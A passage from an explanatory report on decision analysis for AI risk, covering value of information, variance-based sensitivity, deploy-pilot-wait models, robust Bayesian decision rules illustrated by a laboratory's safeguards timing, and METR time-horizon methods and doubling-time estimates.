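| Bayes action | Wait | Act | Act |
| Value of perfect information | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Value of the test | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0 |

At D = 300, the test is worthless, because even a negative result leaves the risk high enough to justify acting. It has value only if D is between 40 and 190. The test's value minus its cost is what Jackson and colleagues call the expected net benefit of sampling. If the test costs 2, the laboratory should run it at D = 120 but not at D = 60.

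The value of new data also depends on what people already know. Jackson and colleagues estimated how many men who have sex with men in London had undiagnosed HIV. When they relied on a survey of 85 clinic patients for a key part of the model, they expected 500 more responses to cut the variance of the estimate by more than half. When they added clinic records and some strong assumptions, even 1,000 more responses would have made no noticeable difference. This second result depends largely on those assumptions, so more data could be worth collecting if they are wrong.

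### How medicine reports both numbers

Health economists have decades of practice with this problem. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that in a health system with a fixed budget, paying for the wrong treatment leaves some patients in worse health, so better evidence has a value that analysts can estimate. To calculate a treatment's net benefit, analysts convert its health gains into money at a chosen price per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health) and subtract the cost of the treatment. They do this for every treatment in thousands of draws.

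A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the share of draws in which each treatment has the highest net benefit, at each price placed on a unit of health benefit. It doesn't show how much better or worse the treatment is than the others. A second plot, the acceptability frontier, shows which treatment has the highest average net benefit. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* (Wolff, Qendri and colleagues, 2022) applied both plots to 37 breast cancer prevention strategies. At some prices, the strategy with the highest average was best in fewer than 20% of draws, because so many of the strategies were similar. *Beyond the cost‐effectiveness acceptability curve* compared seven treatments for varicose veins, and the treatment with the highest average was also the most likely to rank first, with a 54% chance.

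Neither plot shows how large the loss from a wrong choice would be. Wolff and colleagues favour adding expected loss curves, which show the average regret of each option. At D = 120, the laboratory's average regret is 9 if it acts and 11 if it waits. The option with the lowest average regret is always the Bayes action, and its average regret equals the value of perfect information, here 9. The lowest curve therefore shows both which option to choose and the most that further research could be worth.

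Information can be worth little even when the chance of a wrong decision is large. *A model based cost-utility analysis of Embedding referral to structured self-management education* examined a way of getting more people with type 2 diabetes into courses on managing it. At £20,000 per quality-adjusted life-year, the scheme had a 73.1% probability of being cost-effective, which left more than a one in four chance that it was not. Perfect information was still worth only £15.25 per person, because the effects were so small that a wrong choice would do little harm.

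A study can be worth funding even if its value per person is small, as long as the answer applies to many people. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* multiplies the value per user by 988 users a year over five years and treats the total as a ceiling on research spending. Many laboratories and governments could use the same improved forecast of AI progress, so its total value could be far more than any one of them would pay for it.

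Some medical studies now report all of these measures. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* uses 10,000 draws to compute acceptability curves, the frontier, the value of perfect information, and the value of learning particular groups of inputs. Forecasts of AI progress more often include the share of the variance that each input explains.

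### Variance shares

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without growth in computing hardware or human staff. In the model, this requires both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (research output per unit of computing power) to improve fast enough. Tadepalli draws six uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, having chosen the input ranges to span the published evidence.

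The paper attributes 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome to one input, the rate of efficiency progress. Let Y be 1 in a draw with an explosion and 0 in a draw without one. The share for an input x is its first-order Sobol index:

$$S_x = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid x)]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The variance of Y is 0.49 × 0.51, or about 0.25. Learning the rate of efficiency progress exactly would reduce it by 45% on average, to about 0.14. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs, so removing it requires learning both.

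A Sobol index measures the value of information for one particular decision, which is what number to report for Y when the loss is squared error. The best report is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance of Y. Learning everything would reduce that loss to zero, while learning x would reduce it to the average variance that remains. The index is therefore the value of learning x divided by the value of learning everything. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) and *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) both point out this equivalence. Tadepalli's 45% is a good guide for a forecaster deciding what to measure next. A government choosing a policy faces other losses, so the same input may matter much more or much less to it.

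For illustration, we can treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion after all. If an emergency plan costs 1, prevents damage of 10 in an explosion and does nothing otherwise, the government should adopt it, since it prevents expected damage of 4.9. If the government learned that efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth, it would drop the plan and save 1. That happens one time in five, so learning the rate is worth at least 0.2. But if the plan also prevents damage of 3 when there is no explosion, perhaps because it stops ordinary cyberattacks, it is worth its cost in every draw. Learning the rate is then worth nothing, even though the Sobol index is 45% in both cases.

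Straub and colleagues found real decisions in which learning an uncertain input with a large Sobol index would not have helped. In one, Switzerland was choosing among three sites for burying nuclear waste, partly by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising had a large Sobol index at every site. Faster uplift raised the risk at all three, but the same site remained the safest at every rate, so learning the rate would have been worth nothing for that choice.

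They also analysed a simplified decision on whether to build a flood basin on the Danube. With future benefits discounted by 2% a year, the basin had an expected net benefit of €6.8 million. The uncertainty about indirect flood damage had a Sobol index of 0.34, and resolving it was worth €215,000. At a discount rate of 1%, the Sobol index stayed the same, but the expected net benefit rose to €27.7 million and the value of resolving the uncertainty fell to practically zero, because no plausible finding would have stopped the project. That value was highest at a discount rate of about 2.5%, close to the break-even point between building and not building.

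Counting how often new information would change the action is better than using a variance share, but it also leaves out the stakes. In a constructed example from Straub and colleagues with three protection systems, learning one input would change the choice in 37% of cases and was worth €336,000, while learning another would change it in 36% of cases and was worth €459,000.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

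Many firms can choose something between full commitment and doing nothing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait. The surplus from using AI is the firm's own capability, such as usable data and trained staff, multiplied by the quality of the AI frontier. The frontier has quality m today and an unknown quality M next period. The firm starts with capability k, and deployment has a one-off cost of I that it can't recover. With δ as the discount factor and the model's scale factor set to 1, the values of the three actions are

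$$V_{\text{deploy}} = km - I + \delta(k+d)\left[m + \rho(\mathbb{E}[M]-m)\right]$$

$$V_{\text{pilot}} = -c + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{(k+\ell)M - I,\,0\}\right]$$

$$V_{\text{wait}} = \delta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{kM - I,\,0\}\right]$$

The firm wants the option with the highest payoff. A firm that deploys now earns a surplus immediately and gains capability d from experience, but its system captures only a share ρ of later frontier improvement. Tewari calls ρ modularity, because a system with replaceable parts is easier to upgrade. A pilot costs c, earns no surplus and adds capability ℓ. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees M and deploys only if deploying has a positive payoff, so the formulas for those two options each include a maximum with zero.

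Uncertainty about M makes waiting more valuable because a firm that waits can decline to deploy if M turns out to be low. With Tewari's illustrative numbers (k = 0.8, I = 2, m = 1 and δ = 0.95), if M is certain to be 1.8, a firm that waited would earn 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 from deploying. This is less than the cost of 2, so waiting is worth nothing. If M is equally likely to be 1.0 or 2.6, the average is the same, but deployment is profitable when M is 2.6, so waiting is worth 0.038. The value of deploying today is the same in both cases because its formula uses only the average of M.

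Faster expected progress can make a firm less inclined to deploy today. Suppose M improves by the same small amount in every state. A firm that waited gains only in the states where it would go on to deploy, while a firm that has already deployed gains in every state but captures only the share ρ. Waiting becomes more attractive relative to deploying when

$$k\,P(kM > I) > \rho\,(k+d)$$

For a pilot, k + ℓ replaces k on the left side. Tewari sets d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and c = 0.12, and uses a skewed distribution for M. With an average M of 1.8, a firm that waits has a 5% chance of later finding deployment worthwhile. A pilot raises that chance to 57%, because it makes the firm more capable and so able to profit from a weaker frontier. With ρ = 0.2, the right side is 0.20, while the left side is 0.04 for waiting and 0.69 for a pilot. Slightly faster progress would therefore make a pilot more attractive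 relative to deploying now, and waiting less attractive. When the average M reaches 2.4, the left side for waiting is 0.28, so faster progress makes waiting more attractive too.

The first row of the table below follows from the formulas, and the other rows are Tewari's.

| Average M | Modularity ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
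| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

In the model, deploying is best when modularity is high. When the system would be hard to upgrade, waiting is best if the firm expects little progress, and a pilot is best if it expects more. Two firms with the same forecast of AI progress can therefore be right to choose different policies. The break-even modularity is 66% when the average M is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8 and 73% when it is 2.4. It falls at first because moderate progress makes an upgradable system worth having, then rises because very fast progress raises the value of a pilot even more.

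With an average M of 1.8, a pilot beats waiting if it costs less than 0.223. This break-even cost depends on ℓ, which includes only capability that the firm can still use after the underlying AI model changes. A polished demonstration tied to one vendor's product might add almost nothing to ℓ.

Tewari, who works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, presents all these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. The model assumes that modularity is free and that no competitor gains from the firm's delay. When the average M is 2.4 and ρ is 0.2, deploying beats the pilot only if delay costs more than 0.71, which it might for a firm racing for customers.

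The model also treats the capability gained from a pilot as known in advance, so the pilot builds skill but is not an experiment. If the pilot instead adds either 0.8 or nothing, with equal probability, and the firm learns which before deciding whether to deploy, the average gain in capability is still 0.4. But with an average M of 1.8, the pilot's value rises from 0.117 to 0.305, because the firm can commit after a success and hold back after a failure.

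### When waiting brings information

The laboratory in the two-action example learned nothing by waiting. Suppose it can run its imperfect test at month 6 and still install safeguards before month 9, though the rush raises their cost from 10 to 13. At D = 120, waiting for the test has an expected loss of 0.24 × 13 + 0.04 × 120 = 7.9, compared with 10 for acting now. The laboratory should therefore wait for the test, although it should act at once if no test were coming. Waiting for the test remains the better choice as long as rushed safeguards cost less than about 21.7.

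Waiting for information helps only if it arrives before the harm does. None of the ten draws is earlier than 9 months, but the lognormal curve gives about a 1.6% chance that the capability arrives before month 6, in which case the test would come too late. Waiting also doesn't help if the first clear sign of the capability would be the attack. A laboratory that says it is waiting for more evidence should be able to say what that evidence is, when it will arrive and which result would make it act.

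### When a step cannot be undone

Waiting for the test is attractive because the laboratory cannot get its money back once it has acted. If it could install safeguards now for 10 and cancel them for a full refund after a negative test, its expected loss would be 7.2, slightly better than the 7.9 from waiting, because it would avoid the cost of rushing. If the refund were only 5, the laboratory would not cancel, because the expected damage after a negative test is still 6.3. Acting now is as good as waiting only if the refund is at least about 9. Making a precaution cheaper to reverse can therefore strengthen the case for early action as much as a more alarming forecast can.

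When the frontier keeps moving and the firm can choose any moment to commit, irreversibility raises the bar for investing. In a continuous-time version of the model, Tewari lets the frontier grow at an average rate g with volatility σ, and the firm discounts at rate r. The firm should deploy only when the present value of the benefits reaches a multiple of the unrecoverable cost:

$$\text{required multiple} = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\beta(\beta-1) + g\beta - r = 0$$

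Here β is the root above 1. With Tewari's r = 0.10 and g = 0.025, the required multiple is 1.9 at a volatility of 0.2 and 2.9 at 0.4. A firm that deployed as soon as the benefits exceeded the cost would give up the value of its option to wait.

Irreversibility can be a reason to act now as well as a reason to wait. A laboratory that delays protecting its model may not be able to undo a theft, whereas a firm that delays deployment can usually deploy later. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is also hard to reverse, so holding them back preserves option value. Tewari's model includes only the firm's own profits. Economists have also modelled whole societies that can learn about AI before adopting it, where the irreversible outcome may be a catastrophe.

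An analyst can also count irreversibility twice. If D includes the permanent part of the damage, and the calculation includes what the laboratory could do after the test, the expected losses already reflect what the laboratory can and cannot undo. Adding a further margin for caution would change the loss function, and the analyst should state and defend that change.

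## Testing many losses and forecasts at once

Break-even values suit a decision that depends on one or two uncertain numbers. For wider doubt, the analyst can use robust Bayesian analysis, replacing the single loss function or posterior with a class of them and calculating how much the recommended action and its expected loss vary across the class.

Even Savage conceded that an "aura of vagueness" surrounds many personal probabilities (quoted in Watson and Holmes, 2014). According to their paper, *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, research on robustness flourished from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, then declined once new computing methods let statisticians fit more flexible models.

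### Ranking actions without a single loss

The set of Bayes actions contains the best action for every pairing of a loss with a posterior in the class. If the set holds only one action, uncertainty about the loss and the posterior doesn't affect the decision. Usually it holds many, and the analyst can start by discarding dominated actions. One action dominates another if its expected loss is never higher and is lower under at least one pairing.

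There are often too many non-dominated actions to settle a choice, because one action dominates another only if it is at least as good under every pairing of loss and forecast. An action that is slightly better than its rivals under one pairing and much worse under all the others can still be non-dominated. When the action is a single number, such as a date, and the losses are convex (the further from the best action, the steeper the loss), *Optimal actions in problems with convex loss functions* (Arias-Nicolás, Martín and colleagues, 2009) shows that the non-dominated set is essentially the whole interval between the lowest and highest Bayes actions. Dominance then rules out only the dates outside that interval.

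Two rules go further and pick one action. Minimax regret compares each action with the best one under the same pairing, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_{L,\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(a,\theta)] - \min_{a'}\mathbb{E}_\pi[L(a',\theta)]\right\}$$

The conditional gamma-minimax rule leaves out the comparison and picks the action whose largest expected loss is smallest:

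$$\min_a \max_{L,\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[L(a,\theta)]$$

Gamma is the usual symbol for a class of priors, and "conditional" means that the analyst applies the rule after seeing the data. With one loss and one posterior, both rules give the Bayes action. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) explains that with several priors the rules can give different actions, because the best achievable result varies by prior and only the regret rule accounts for this.

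### The safeguards date with k between 3 and 12

Suppose the laboratory's staff accept the ten draws of the arrival date but disagree about the cost ratio k in the unequal linear loss, with values ranging from 3 to 12. *Bayesian Robustness with Quantile Loss Functions*, by Arias, Hernández and colleagues, proves that for losses of this shape the non-dominated actions lie between two quantiles of the posterior. Here those quantiles are months 9 and 15, so the staff still have a six-month range of dates to argue over. Every date in that range is a Bayes action for some k, because all dates from month 9 to month 12 tie at k = 9 and all dates from month 12 to month 15 tie at k = 4.

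| Date | Expected loss at k = 3 | Expected loss at k = 12 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30.0 | 30.0 | 11.4 |
| Month 9 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 2.4 |
| Month 11.7 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Month 12 | 19.2 | 21.9 | 0.9 |
| Month 15 | 18.6 | 26.7 | 5.7 |

The minimax regret choice is month 11.7. Its regret is at most 0.8, where 1 is the loss from acting one month early, and that is about 4% of the expected loss. So although the recommended date can move by six months, a compromise adds very little to the expected loss. The staff could agree on month 12 without resolving their disagreement about k.

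An action can also be optimal under one loss and perform poorly under another. Month 15 is the Bayes action at k = 3, but at k = 12 its regret is 5.7, so its expected loss is 27% above the minimum. A report that gave only the range of recommended dates would make months 12 and 15 look equally defensible.

Analysts also report the range of expected loss, which is the gap between an action's highest and lowest expected loss over the class. This range is a poor guide to what to do. Today is the worst date in the table for having the safeguards ready, yet its range is zero, because safeguards that are ready today are never late and their expected loss is 30 whatever k is.

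The conditional gamma-minimax rule has a different weakness. Every date has at least as high an expected loss at k = 12 as at k = 3, so the rule considers only k = 12 and picks month 9. In effect, whoever holds the highest k decides the date. Worse, the chosen date depends on the units of loss. If the laboratory assigns a loss of 1 to a month's lateness, a month's earliness has a loss of 1/k, the largest expected losses occur at k = 3, and the rule picks month 15. The same change of units moves the minimax regret date only from month 11.7 to month 12.6.

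Arias-Nicolás and colleagues propose minimizing the largest percentage increase over the best achievable loss, which removes the problem of units. This gives month 11.8, with an expected loss at most 4.0% above the best. But percentages can mislead when the class contains forecasts of very different precision. In their own example, the loss is squared error and three posteriors have means of 0, 0.5 and 1 and variances of 10, 5 and 0.1. Minimax regret gives 0.5, while the percentage rule gives 0.91, close to the mean of the most confident posterior. The largest regret is 0.25 under minimax regret and 0.83 under the percentage rule. A laboratory whose mistakes cost money or cause damage should prefer minimax regret, unless it has some reason to trust the confident forecaster.

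A strict Bayesian would object to all of these rules and put a probability distribution on k instead. If k is equally likely to be 3 or 12, the expected loss is the same as at k = 7.5, and the laboratory should choose month 12. Averaging over k is sensible when k is an uncertain fact, such as the monthly cost of attacks. It is harder to defend when k reflects a disagreement about values, because the staff would first have to agree on how much weight to give each person's values.

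### When the forecast is in doubt too

Suppose a second model of AI progress makes every draw 50% later, and the staff can't tell which model is right. The non-dominated dates then run from month 9 to month 22.5. The minimax-regret date is month 13.6, but its largest regret is 3.5, more than four times the earlier figure. Settling on one model, or on one value of k, would bring the largest regret down to 1.3 or less. It is much higher when both are uncertain because the best date then ranges from month 9 (early forecast, high k) to month 22.5 (late forecast, low k).

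With a class of priors, it also matters when the laboratory commits to a rule. An ordinary Bayesian can plan a response to each possible test result in advance and will still want to follow the plan when the result arrives. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that this generally fails with several priors. In an example from Arias-Nicolás and colleagues, a statistician must use one toss of a coin to estimate its chance of landing heads, under squared error, and is unsure which of two priors to use. The gamma-minimax plan made before the toss is to estimate 0.667 after a head, but the conditional rule applied after seeing a head gives 0.5625. A laboratory that publishes its planned response to a dangerous test result may likewise find that applying its cautious rule after the result leads to a different response. It should decide early which of the two calculations will be binding.

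### Reweighting the draws

An analyst who lists alternative forecasts by hand may miss the one that matters. Watson and Holmes search for it systematically, using a method that economists had developed for policy under uncertainty. They start from the fitted posterior, π₀, and consider every distribution π within a chosen distance C of it. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \int \pi(\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi(\theta)}{\pi_0(\theta)}\,d\theta \le C$$

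It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Within that distance, the analyst looks for the distribution that gives action a its highest expected loss. This is the same as maximizing the expected loss minus a penalty of 1/λ for each nat of divergence. At the maximum, L(a, θ) − (1/λ) log(π/π₀) must be the same for every θ, which gives

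$$\pi^*(\theta) = \frac{\pi_0(\theta)\,e^{\lambda L(a,\theta)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{\lambda L(a,\theta)}\right]}$$

The analyst reweights the stored draws, giving each a weight proportional to e^(λL). Raising λ moves weight towards the draws in which the action has higher losses, and the analyst stops when the divergence reaches C. At λ = 0, the weights are equal and the result is the ordinary expected loss. As λ grows without limit, all the weight goes to the worst draw, as in Wald's minimax rule.

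To check whether action a still beats action b, the analyst replaces the loss with the difference L(a, θ) − L(b, θ), so that both actions are judged under the same forecast. Otherwise each action would be judged under its own worst forecast, and the comparison would mean little.

In the act-or-wait case, where acting costs 10 and an early arrival without safeguards costs D, the laboratory should wait at D = 60. The choice flips when the probability of early arrival rises from 0.10 to 10/60, or 0.167. To get there, the draw of 9 months must gain weight, from 10% to 16.7%, and each of the others must fall from 10% to 9.3%. The divergence is

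$$0.167\,\ln\frac{0.167}{0.1} + 0.833\,\ln\frac{0.833}{0.9} = 0.021 \text{ nats}$$

If D were only 11, the probability would have to reach 0.91, a divergence of 1.8 nats.

A small change in the forecast can flip the recommendation even when little is at stake. In the choice of date at k = 3, month 12 overtakes month 15 at a divergence of 0.007 nats, but even at 0.021 nats, month 15 is worse than month 12 by at most 0.4. The analyst should therefore report both the divergence at which the recommendation changes and the regret from ignoring the change.

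Reweighting cannot produce an arrival in month 5 if no draw is that early. Watson (2016), in *Investigations into the robustness of statistical decisions*, points out that the divergence depends only on the draws' weights, not their dates. Moving 5% of the probability from month 80 to month 9 therefore counts as no bigger a change than moving it from month 12 to month 9. The formula also requires e^(λL) to have a finite average. Watson and Holmes assume that the analyst can cap the loss, perhaps at the GDP of the United States, but the cap could then determine the answer, as the cut-off did under the LINEX loss.

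A simpler diagnostic from the same paper averages each action's loss over only its worst draws. At D = 60, waiting has the lower average if the analyst keeps at least the worst 60% of draws, but acting is better if the analyst keeps fewer. Watson and Holmes apply this diagnostic to a hypothetical decision about whether Britain should fund a vaccine. The status quo had a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its worst outcomes were worse, so a modest error in the model could reverse the choice.

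### Is 0.021 nats a small distance?

Nobody has a natural feel for a nat. The statistician Robert McCulloch suggested comparing the divergence with a coin toss, an idea that *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence* (2019) extends to other measures of distance. A divergence of d nats is as bad as treating a coin as fair when its probability of heads is p, where

$$d = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left[4p(1-p)\right]$$

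For 0.021 nats, p is 0.60. A 60/40 coin is easy to mistake for a fair one after only a few tosses. However, Watson doubts that the comparison applies to continuous distributions with many dimensions.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent ask instead whether the available data are enough to distinguish the two distributions. If the true probability is 0.167, each independent case adds 0.021 on average to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio against 0.10. The ratio would typically reach ten to one after about 110 cases. The laboratory will never have that many, because a dangerous capability arrives for the first time only once.

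Watson also suggests checking how many effective draws remain after reweighting. Here, 4,000 independent draws would still be worth about 3,800. That is enough to calculate the reweighted average accurately, but it is no evidence about whether the reweighted forecast is plausible.

The best check may be to ignore the radius and set limits on a quantity that people understand, as Robert and Rousseau (2016) suggest in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*. They argue that these neighbourhoods are too abstract for anyone to choose their size by intuition or knowledge of the subject. For the laboratory, the question is whether an informed person could put the probability of arrival within a year at one in six. Replacing the ten draws with the similar lognormal curve already raises it to 14.3%, and a forecaster with two early draws in ten would put it at 20%. By that standard,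 0.021 nats is a small distance, and the recommendation to wait is fragile.

Robert and Rousseau's sharper criticism concerns large data sets. If the posterior is normal, a divergence of 0.021 nats allows its mean to move by a fifth of a standard deviation. With a hundred times as much data, the standard deviation is a tenth as large, so the mean can move only a tenth as far and the recommendation looks ten times as secure. But if the data come from the wrong kind of task, the error this causes does not shrink. A fixed radius therefore gives the most reassurance when a bad model produces a precise forecast.

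The statistician Herman Rubin observed that a Bayesian decision depends on the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product. In the act-or-wait case, raising the damage D from 60 to 100 flips the decision just as raising the probability from 0.10 to 0.167 does. An analyst who reweights the draws is therefore also testing the effect of errors in the damage estimate.

### What more data can settle

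Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, worked out how quickly the effect of disagreement over the loss shrinks as data accumulate. In their simplest case, the data are normal and the losses are versions of squared error that weight overestimates and underestimates differently. Quadrupling the data then roughly halves the gap between the largest and smallest Bayes actions and quarters the largest regret from using plain squared error.

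More generally, they prove that the set of Bayes actions, the largest regret and the range of expected loss all approach limits, with errors that shrink like 1/√n for n observations. Regret shrinks faster, like 1/n, if the same action would be optimal under every loss in the class once the unknown parameter was known.

The proofs require the posterior to concentrate around one parameter value, and the usual estimate of that value to be approximately normal in large samples. Each loss must be smooth and have a single clear minimum at that value, and these properties must hold uniformly across the class. The same theorems cover doubts about the prior if every prior in the class is smooth and has a density well above zero near that value. If the model is wrong, the posterior still concentrates on a value within that model, and the recommendations converge around that value.

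The limiting set may also be wide. Abraham and Cadre consider how high to build a dam, using 100 simulated peak water levels and a class of losses around a standard cost formula. The best height is 4.5 metres under the standard formula, but it ranges from 2.7 to 7.7 metres across the class. More data would not narrow this range, because the best heights would still span about five metres even if the builder knew the distribution of water levels exactly.

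Choosing the safeguards date is a problem of the same type. Data on AI progress can improve the laboratory's estimate of the distribution of arrival times, but they don't reveal the arrival time. Even if the laboratory knew that the lognormal curve was correct, the best choice would still be 9.5 months for k = 12 and 15.5 months for k = 3.

Some quantities stay uncertain no matter how much data we collect. For example, measurements of time horizons do not show how long a horizon an AI system needs for a serious cyberattack. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that in such cases the data narrow the quantity to a region of possible values, and the prior alone determines the probabilities within it. Central banks have the same problem when their data are consistent with many effects of a change in interest rates. In *Evidence-Based Policy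 Choice in Macroeconomics*, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) minimize the worst posterior expected loss over all the effects consistent with the data, and also derive a version based on regret. A laboratory could treat the horizon needed for a serious cyberattack in the same way.

### A few losses or a whole class

Suppose an analyst tries k = 5, 6 and 8, gets month 12 as the recommended date each time, and calls the result robust. The agreement is weak evidence of robustness because any k between 4 and 9 gives the same date, so the three trials are closer to one test than to three. They also don't show that the date changes at k = 3 and k = 12, or how large the loss from choosing month 12 would be if k were different.

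A bound over the class gives that figure. For a fixed date, expected loss is linear in k. The best achievable loss at each k is the minimum of many such lines, so it is concave. Regret is the difference between the two, so it is convex and largest at one end of the range. Checking k = 3 and k = 12 is therefore enough to prove that month 12 has a regret of at most 0.9 at every value in between. Abraham and Cadre use a similar argument for a class of infinitely many loss functions. They set upper and lower limits on how steeply the loss can change with the action, and show that the largest regret occurs at one of the two limits.

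The bound holds only within the class, so the analyst has to justify what the class includes. A class that allows every positive k rules out almost nothing, since its Bayes actions run from month 9 to month 80. A narrow class can exclude a view that somebody seriously holds. The LINEX loss with b = −0.1, whose Bayes action is month 57.8, is outside the class. Even with the original shape of loss, a colleague who thinks lateness is 20 times as bad as earliness would put the regret of month 12 at 3.3.

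## AI time horizons: one data set, several forecasts

The safeguards example used ten invented arrival dates. A laboratory could instead estimate dates by extending the trend in METR's time horizons to a level it considers dangerous. Analysts using nearly the same data get dates that differ by years.

### From task results to a horizon

METR times paid software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the 29% of the 228 tasks that have no usable timing, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

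METR's original method fits a logistic curve to each AI system j. If p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes an engineer t minutes, then

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta_j\log_2 t$$

Here α measures how capable the system is, and β measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the 80% horizon, for which the left side is 1.39. A system with α = 8 and β = 1 would have a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% horizon of 98 minutes.

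The choice of percentage matters for safeguards because an attacker who can retry after each failure may need a success rate of only 10%. The 10% horizon of the same system is almost 20 hours.

### A better curve for the same tasks

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. Their baseline gives every system the same slope β, a variant METR had already tried. It beats METR's original method on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

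The baseline still assumes that doubling the human time always makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian's first alternative drops this assumption. It replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve f, which can rise steeply in some places and slowly in others but never falls. Their second alternative also gives each task i its own difficulty θ:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 T_i) + \xi_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$$

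T is the time a human takes to do the task, ξ is a shift shared by all tasks in the same family, and ε is a shift specific to the task. The log odds of success are α − βθ.

This second model also allows the outcomes of one system's repeated attempts at the same task to be correlated. Under the baseline, independent attempts would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%, so ten runs of one system on one task provide much less information than ten independent trials would.

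To compare the models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, hid one group at a time, fitted each model to the rest and scored its predictions for the hidden tasks. They used four scores and three ways of weighting the tasks. One score is a decision loss like those in the safeguards examples. At level q, a model's loss is q if it puts a system's chance of success above q and the system fails, and 1 − q if it puts the chance below q and the system succeeds. At q = 0.8, trusting a system that fails is four times as bad as distrusting one that would have succeeded. The Brier score, the squared error of a probability, adds up these losses over all values of q.

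Both alternatives had better average scores than the baseline on all 12 measures. For most individual AI systems, the differences are too uncertain to establish an improvement, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling results across systems.

The fitted curve f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so a system can move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest gain in ability. Moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger gain, although both are tenfold increases. The new method therefore substantially changes the estimates for six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. The three methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems.

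A laboratory that forecasts from today's frontier can therefore use either method for its starting point. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their fit does not use release dates. They warn that f could turn flat or steep again beyond the tasks they analysed, which run up to about 30 hours. Extending the line to tasks of several months assumes that f does neither.

### How fast the horizon is growing

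The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with the current 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest systems. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (95% interval 107 to 161), and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR attributes these drops mostly to the change in tasks. For example, the time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

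Estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. The new set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12.2 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

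Two other estimates are similar. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the METR trend with its own judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) cut his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland cut the same figure to 4.5. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a separate set of cyber tasks. Its estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

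| Estimate | Doubling time in months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 6.5 | 3.6-fold |
| METR, since 2023 | 4.3 | 7-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 2.9 | 17-fold |
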